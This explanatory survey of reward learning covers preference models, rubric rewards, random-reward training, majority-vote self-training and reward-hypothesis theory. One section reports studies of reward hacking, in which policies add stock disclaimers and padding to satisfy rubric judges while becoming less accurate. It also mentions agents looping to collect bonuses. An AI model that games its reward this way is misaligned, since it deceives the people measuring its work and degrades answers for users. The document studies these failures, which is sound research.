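Regret also separates good decisions from good luck. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, a clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a high partial return but also positive regret. The researchers suspect that people can judge clips by either measure, and that instructions or interface design could influence which one they use.

The researchers built a game to see which model fits real choices. In the game, a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract small amounts. Online workers learned the rules, with the points expressed as dollars, and then compared short clips of the van. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

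The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip, which means the typical probabilities given to the person's actual choice were about 57%, 54% and 50%. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often when there were few comparisons. With several hundred or more, the rewards learned with either model always led to near-perfect driving.

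These results come from one simple game in which people knew the exact value of everything. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which they are less likely to do in fields they don't know well.

### Mistaking progress for reward

The *optimal advantage* is the negative of the regret for a single step. It compares an action with the best possible one instead of with the policy's average, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

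In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by partial return. Both models of choice add up a number for each step of a clip and compare the totals. The network will therefore fit whatever number people's choices are based on, here the optimal advantage. The developers then treat it as a reward and train a policy to maximize its total.

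The reward model learns something like the calls in a game of hot and cold, in which someone with an idea of where the moves should lead judges whether each one was good.

This mix-up is harmless if the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. No policy can then total more than 0, and the only way to reach 0 is to choose the best action every time, so the best behaviour is the same as under the true reward. Learning can also be faster. In the grid, the true reward is −1 for every step, so the learner has to discover which steps lead to the goal. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the learner can tell immediately whether a step was good.

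Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the scores. Suppose the network's scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The network's predictions about people's choices stay the same. But stepping away and back now adds 1 point to the total, so a learner that maximises the total will go back and forth forever, as it would under the reward on Knox's slides that gave points for every step towards the goal. If the scores are too low instead, every loop loses points, and the learner will try to end the episode even in tasks where it ought to keep going.

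Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They compared a policy that maximises the total score with one that takes the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the result depended, as predicted, on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and on whether the best behaviour would end the episode. So the mistake rarely mattered in these worlds, but when it did, the cause was a constant that can't be inferred from people's choices.

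One remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with the reward for the extra steps fixed at 0. This moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. Removing early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, also prevents the problem, because every episode then has the same number of steps and therefore the same number of added constants.

Developers of language models have mostly avoided the problem by treating each reply as a complete task. With no later steps to add up, the best reply is the one with the highest score, whether the score is a reward or an optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting the score as an optimal advantage makes more sense for conversations, where people may judge a reply partly by where it is likely to lead. If developers added up scores over a whole conversation, the constant would matter again, and scores that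 were too high could reward a chatbot for prolonging it.

### Writing part of the standard down

A rubric lists in advance some of the reasons that a reward model would otherwise have to infer from people's choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another language model judged the trained model's answers against these criteria.

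In the simplest version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a pitfall 0.9. For example, if a question about chest pain has one criterion of each type, an answer that tells the person to call an ambulance (essential) and doesn't recommend an unsafe drug (pitfall), but misses the other two, earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66.

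Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a fixed top and bottom. A score of 1 means the judge decided that the answer met every criterion. In the other version, the judge reads the criteria and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, so a list of criteria seems to help most when the judge can still consider the answer as a whole.

The researchers also trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. In every row of this table, the judge gave a single overall mark.

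| What the judge had to go on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each raised the score by about 8 points, and using a reference answer to write the rubric added roughly another 4. Rubrics that used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", produced worse results than rubrics written for each question.

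In these comparisons, a judge gave a more useful reward with a rubric than without one. The researchers didn't test a reward model fitted to human choices, so the results don't show whether rubrics work better than that. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained with them. But there were smaller gains, of up to 7% in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that uses no rubric.

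### What a list leaves out

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models from different companies check the results.

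With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the quality measured by the three checkers levelled off. The checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited early in the medical training, and 65% by the end. In about a third of errors, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. With the strong judge, the rejection rate was only 15–21% and didn't rise during training.

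*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A policy learns from the total, so if a judge overrates long or flattering answers, training will encourage those answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using several judges together as the reward and accounting for their disagreement.

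Better judging doesn't help with anything missing from the rubric, though. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the original model. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

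The probable reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or being correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one criterion that gives credit for advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. Over training, the share of criteria for including things that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it met slightly fewer of the others. Its answers also got longer and contained more false claims.

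Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or beside the point. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76% of the weight is for including things. The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would fix the problem. Another limitation is that the judges that preferred the original model were language models, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as often as experts agree with each other.

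A person comparing two answers can react to a fault missing from a written list of criteria, so some researchers combine comparisons with written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts its criteria to each pair of answers instead of scoring every answer against a fixed list. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. It rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded human preference, so the rubrics have to account for people's choices.

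## Can a learner improve when nobody judges quality?

The rewards described so far all depended on a person, a test or another model judging quality. Training a model without that judgement is one way to find out how much it contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for maths.

### Rewards from a coin flip

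The researchers trained the model with GRPO, using 16 answers to each problem, and changed only the reward rule. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
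| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | 21.4 points |
| Any final answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The rewarded wrong answers were ones the model itself often gave, so many may have been nearly right. Coin-flip rewards had no such connection to quality, yet they eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points whether they went to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers. Rewarding no answers had no effect, because every advantage was then zero.

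With random rewards, GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely. Most answers in both groups would have been correct, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards worked.

Llama and OLMo2 models trained in the same way gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed from them in often writing Python code in its solutions. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

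Problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the gain, averaged over the different rewards. Much of the improvement was also possible without training. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Even with meaningless Latin placeholder text in its prompt, the untrained Qwen model scored 68.8%, almost as much as after training on random rewards. This suggests that the 49.4% score understated what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including this one, by comparing the papers' scores with official or standardised ones. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

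### Where the gain could come from

A reward decided by a coin flip is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so over many repetitions the changes cancel out. But a single training run has only one sequence of flips, and each update changes what the policy writes next, so the policy can drift a long way. Researchers disagree about why it would drift towards better answers.

Shao and colleagues suspected that *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far the policy moves on each batch of answers, strengthens existing habits such as writing code. Once a rewarded token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Among tokens rewarded by chance, those that were already common can therefore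 gain more probability than rare ones.

Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still did well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens in those runs, which makes it an unlikely source of a 21-point gain. Clipping may make training steadier, but random rewards can evidently improve accuracy without it.

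Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training data ended. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on those problems, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

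Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the starting model matters more. When most of a model's answers are correct, there are fewer wrong ones for a coin flip to reward by mistake. They calculate how much of the push towards correct answers is lost, on average, when coin flips replace a proper check. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 units if 8 answers are correct, 3 if 12 are, and 1.75 if 14 are. But these figures equal the whole push a proper check would have given, so the coin flips still provide none on average. The calculation can explain why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but not where an improvement comes from.

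Their experiments give the idea some support. A strong Llama model, trained to imitate a better reasoner, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Training then became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when the training problems were much harder. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but memorisation could still explain it, because the researchers report that both the model's base and its teacher had also been exposed to MATH-500. A smaller Qwen maths model that had probably seen the benchmark too gained much less, though, so exposure alone isn't enough to produce a large gain.

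### Same answers, same coin flips

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the strength explanation by keeping the answers fixed. They used two *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. One came from the end of its main training on general text, and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of selected material that included school-style maths.

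Each of the two checkpoints wrote a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to these answers and trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times per combination. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same rewards, so neither had more wrong answers rewarded by mistake.

| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best run's final accuracy |
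|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the difference must come from the learner. But the 80% run is misleading by itself, because its 66.5-point gain accounts for nearly all of the mean gain of 4.5 points across 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The 13.7-point mean in the last row is better evidence, since it would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

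A program generated the problems from templates, so the model is unlikely to have memorised their answers. The model could still have learned that type of problem from its later training material, and random rewards may have helped it use what it had learned.

Mao and colleagues measure what they call *reachability*, the best average performance a model can reach through training, given limits on the method, the information supplied and the amount of training. A model's current score can be a poor guide to its reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% before being trained on correct rewards, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

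OLMo-2 checkpoints were also trained in the usual way, on answers that each one wrote as it went along. Very early in OLMo-2's training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of its main training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But this was the best result among twelve checkpoints from that later stage. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8.

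In another test, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. One version kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The other replaced the instruction with random tokens too. The researchers trained models on both versions with random rewards, then tested the models on real questions.

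The best of 32 runs with the instruction raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every measurement in 32 runs, although training changed the model's parameters by a similar amount. The instruction probably led the model to produce something like a worked solution, so the coin-flip rewards could strengthen useful habits. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to express its answers more reliably.

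### Does picking the best run count as feedback?

The random rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, but identifying the best run requires that information. To find the run that reached 80%, someone has to mark all 16 trained models against an answer key.

Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits about the correct answers, which is 4 bits for 16 runs. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. If a developer picked the best model, trained several copies of it with new coin flips and picked again, the test would act as a reward.

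Averages over all the runs reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Before the main experiments, the researchers used the results of 1,224 runs with different settings to choose the learning rate, so answer keys helped tune the procedure that produced even the average gains.

### Letting the model vote

A model's own answers can provide a more informative signal than a coin flip. If a policy solves a problem several times and keeps getting 12, then 12 is more likely to be right than a number it gets once. *Majority-vote training* turns this agreement into a reward:

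1. The policy writes several answers to a problem that has no answer key.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
3. Every answer with that result gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy, which then answers the next problem.

Suppose the correct result is 18 and the policy's eight answers are 12, 12, 7, 9, 15, 20, 31 and 44. The vote chooses 12, which is wrong. Yet six of the eight rewards match those a proper verifier would give, because the other six answers are also wrong and get 0. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one training run, only 37% of the majority results were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

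Despite that 92%, the vote can reinforce a wrong answer. A verifier would have given all eight answers 0, and GRPO would have learned nothing from them. With the vote, the two answers that gave 12 each get an advantage of about 1.7, so the policy becomes more likely to give that answer again. The method helps when the correct answer is already the most common one but the policy doesn't always reach it.

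In that study, training with majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the competition questions themselves, without their answers. Some of those questions may also have been in its original training data. When Shao and colleagues applied the method to models from other families, it often gave no gain.

Confidence rewards give higher scores to answers the policy was surer of while writing, which roughly means it put most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. This can help when the policy's confident answers tend to be correct. But Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could rise while the policy became less certain, and that a policy could become very certain without getting better. So confidence does not itself make answers improve, even if the two sometimes rise together.

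### How self-training collapses

When the reward is a majority vote, a policy can get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time it tries a problem, whether or not that answer is correct. A policy that answered 12 to every problem would get a perfect score. Once all eight answers to a problem agree, their advantages are zero, so the group can't correct a shared mistake.

Real training runs fail in much the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, and another in which the policy's accuracy during training fell from 44% to 2.4%. The reward kept rising in both. One study they cover tested several rewards that models derive from their own outputs, using full-sized training sets. Every reward eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

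Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

Adding a small amount of outside checking to a vote among the policy's own answers helps a lot. In one experiment, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, as long as the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random. In another, training with a program that checked formal proofs of the majority answer gave three models about the same average scores as training on correct answers.

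### Measuring what the reward added

Part of a performance gain can come from the learner, so a gain doesn't prove that the reward contained information about quality. Training the same model on random rewards gives a rough estimate of that part. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. For OLMo-2 at the end of its main training, the difference was about 75 points.

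The subtraction is only rough, because the two kinds of reward can change a model in different ways. Both correct rewards and coin flips made Qwen write more code at first, but its use of code later declined only with correct rewards, as it got better at solving problems in words.

Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results against random rewards, using models from more than one family, and using tests written after the models' training data ended. This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Developers could make the same comparison with random rewards for a reward model trained on human choices by shuffling its scores among the answers to each prompt and seeing how much of the improvement remained.

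## Does a reward signal contain a goal?

A goal can be an end state, such as a marked square in a grid, or a set of preferences about how things turn out. Most formal work on reward uses the second meaning. In that sense, a reward can contain a goal without marking an attempt as finished.

The best-known claim about this is the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the learner receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

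They treat a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are complete records of what the learner observed and did. The ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another, because results often depend on luck. They prove that a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four of these come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice.

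### Five conditions on a goal

*Completeness* means that for every pair of histories, the ranking either places one above the other or treats them as equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some values may have no common scale. Their examples are happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and breakfast.

Being unable to rank two things is different from ranking them equally. If you like apples and bananas equally, adding a coin to the apple should make you choose the apple. Someone torn between a career in music and one in law would probably still be torn after a small pay rise in one of them.

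A reward gives every option a number, so it ranks the two careers even if nobody can. In the backflip experiment, people could decline to compare two clips, but the reward network still scored both. A system that has to act arguably needs a ranking, but the numbers don't show which rankings reflect a real preference and which only fill a gap. *Three Dogmas* asks researchers to notice which goals rewards exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up rewards.

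*Transitivity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A group's preferences can violate this even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three friends are choosing dinner. One ranks pizza above curry above sushi, another ranks curry above sushi above pizza, and the last ranks sushi above pizza above curry. Two of the three prefer pizza to curry, two prefer curry to sushi, and two prefer sushi to pizza. Reward models usually learn from many people's choices, so the same problem can arise for them.

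*Independence* means that if A is better than B, mixing each with the same third option can't reverse the order. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest service that damages no more than 10% of parcels. A careful driver damages 5% and a fast driver 20%, so the firm prefers the careful one. Then it starts sending half its parcels by train, which damages none. With the fast driver carrying the other half, total damage is 10%, so the firm now prefers the fast driver. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate independence.

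*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose a taxi company puts safety strictly first and uses speed only to break ties. It ranks a 20-minute trip above a 30-minute trip, and a 30-minute trip above a crash. It prefers the slow route if the quick one adds any risk of a crash, and the quick route otherwise. No level of risk makes the two routes equally good, so the company's preferences violate continuity. Few people are this strict, since anyone who drives to save time accepts some danger.

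The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, is the new one. Putting the same step before two histories may shrink the difference in their values by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step, but it can't reverse their order. You would break this condition if you preferred pasta to curry for dinner, except on days when you had pasta for lunch.

When all five conditions hold, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

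u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is a discounted total of rewards, much like the one reinforcement learning methods already maximise. If only the fifth condition fails, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so a learner with limited memory might not be able to compute it.

Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices violate the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from how people behave in pursuing it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less helpful to developers of reward models, who have only people's actual choices to learn from.

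### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could express with a Markov reward. In one of their examples, a learner has the same two actions available in two situations and should choose a different one in each. Choosing between pasta and curry for lunch and again for dinner is the same kind of task if all you want is variety.

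Let pasta and curry earn rewards a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner. The two varied plans earn a + d and b + c, and the two repetitive plans earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d. So if both varied plans earn 10, the repetitive plans together earn 20, and at least one of those earns 10 or more. No choice of numbers puts both varied plans above both repetitive ones.

A reward could still produce a varied day by favouring one particular plan, such as pasta for lunch and curry for dinner, but it can't express that the reverse would be equally good. Another solution is to count lunch as part of the situation at dinner, so that the dinner reward can depend on what lunch was.

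A learner with a poor memory could write itself a note. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward maximisation doesn't explain this kind of behaviour well, because writing the note brings no immediate reward. But they accept that such behaviour may eventually raise reward. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable behaviours were less alike.

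A language model usually gets one score for a whole reply, so the score can depend on anything in that reply. Such a score is still limited when the goal concerns several replies. If someone asks for a joke every morning, scoring each joke separately can't reward variety unless the earlier jokes are in the prompt.

Other ways of stating objectives avoid some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them, including logical formulas and rewards with several dimensions. It argues that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

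### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

If one reward signal suits a goal, infinitely many do, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Suitable signals can also differ in less obvious ways.

Designers often add bonuses for progress because a learner that gets points only at the end may learn very slowly. Such bonuses can teach the wrong behavior. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist that got a bonus for progress toward its destination learned to ride in loops and collect the bonus repeatedly.

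Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, which gives every situation a number, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. This is called *potential-based shaping*. If γ is 1, a route through situations 0, 1, 2 and 3 earns a total bonus of

(Φ(1) − Φ(0)) + (Φ(2) − Φ(1)) + (Φ(3) − Φ(2)) = Φ(3) − Φ(0)

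When the bonuses along a route are added up, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so a loop adds no total bonus because it ends where it began. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, every route from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the best route stays the best. With γ below 1, the terms cancel in the same way once later rewards are discounted.

In the grid where each step loses 1 point, if Φ is minus the number of steps left to the goal, a step towards the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0 with the bonus, and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. From two squares away, the shortest route earns −2 without the bonus and 0 with it. A route with one detour earns −4 without the bonus and −2 with it, so the detour loses 2 points in both versions.

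The two rewards assign quite different values to individual steps but favour the same behaviour. The shaped values are also the optimal advantages for this grid. A reward model could learn these advantages if people judged clips by regret.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore guides learning without changing the goal.

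A difference in potential can also be the whole goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that, under some standard conditions, this happens when preferences depend only on where a history starts and ends. The total reward is then Φ(end) − Φ(start). Endings can now differ in potential, so the learner does best by finishing where the potential is high.

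### What unlimited data would leave open

Reward learning infers a reward from people's behaviour or choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data from people who behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
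|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Anything that doesn't affect which actions are best |
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy choices between complete episodes | Potential-based bonuses with the same potential at every start, and rewards for steps the learner can't reach |
| Choices between gambles on complete episodes | The same bonuses and unreachable steps, and the overall scale |

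"Noisy" choices here follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the rate of mistakes reveals the size of each gap. The second row therefore leaves so little undetermined, although determining the offset requires clips of different lengths.

If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order in which they prefer outcomes. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 put three outcomes in the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 0, but the two sets can lead a learner to different choices. Suppose the learner can have the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the other two. With the first set, the certain outcome is better, because it scores 2 and the coin toss averages 1.5. With the second, the coin toss is better, because it averages 50.

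Often the missing information doesn't matter. All the other rows in the table contain enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, even though several leave the exact reward unknown. The missing information becomes a problem when a developer uses the learned reward in a different environment.

Suppose a door leads to a kitchen half the time and a garden the other half. A reward of 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden has the same average as a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 4 for the garden, so we can't tell which is right from an expert's decisions about whether to use the door. In a house where the door always leads to the kitchen, the first reward makes the door worth 4 and the second makes it worth 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from this kind of behaviour can take almost any value wherever a new environment works differently from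 the old one. Comparing clips of the kitchen and the garden would show which reward is right in this case, but clips from the old environment can't include a step that was impossible there.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

In language model training, the best policy also depends on the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the *reference policy* (the model before reward training) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the outputs y that the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

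Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. So r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every output, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

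With β = 1 and scores of 2, 3 and 5 for the three drafts, the numerator of this fraction is 0.5 × e² = 3.69 for A, 0.3 × e³ = 6.03 for B and 0.2 × e⁵ = 29.68 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 39.40, gives the fifth column below.

| Draft | Score | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
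| C | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The policy moves towards the better drafts, but there is no score at which a draft starts to count as a success. As with the policy gradient, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, here because dividing by Z cancels it. The probabilities are therefore the same whether all three drafts are excellent or all are awful, as long as the gaps between their scores are the same.

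The gaps between scores do matter. If draft B scored 4.9 instead of 3, the order of the drafts wouldn't change, but with β = 1 the best policy would write B 55% of the time and C only 40%.

In a reward model that fits people's choices, these gaps reflect how often people prefer one output to another. If people prefer one summary to another 75% of the time, the gap is 1.10, and with β = 1 the best policy triples the odds of producing the preferred summary relative to the other. If the two were equally likely before training, the trained policy produces the preferred summary three times as often, the same ratio in which people chose them.

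Without the penalty, the best policy would write draft C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this would be bad even if C were the best draft, because a language model should produce a range of outputs. They interpret the formula as a belief update that starts from the reference policy and treats the reward as evidence. In their view, this explains the method's success better than the idea of maximising reward does.

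They contrast this with a filter, which does separate acceptable drafts from unacceptable ones. Suppose the rule is that the model must never swear, and only draft A contains a swear word. The filter multiplies A's probability by 0 and the others by 1, then rescales them, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C. The ratio of B's probability to C's stays the same because both drafts pass.

The formula applies to verifiers too, as Fan points out. If half of a model's answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the best policy is right 73% of the time with β = 1 and over 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. The verifier has a clear success condition, but because of the penalty, the best policy favors right answers but still allows wrong ones. Real training methods only approximate these optimal policies.

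### Why adding up good moments can go wrong

People who write rewards by hand often treat them as scores for how good each moment is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The learner can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

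The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Giving 1 point whenever the learner isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% of participants tried something more elaborate, and 53% submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One of them chose these numbers:

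| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This reward describes good and bad moments fairly sensibly, but the best policy under it is to keep drinking and never eat. A learner that stays by the water and drinks earns 0.3 points per step, or about 60 over the whole game. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point for every step back to the water.

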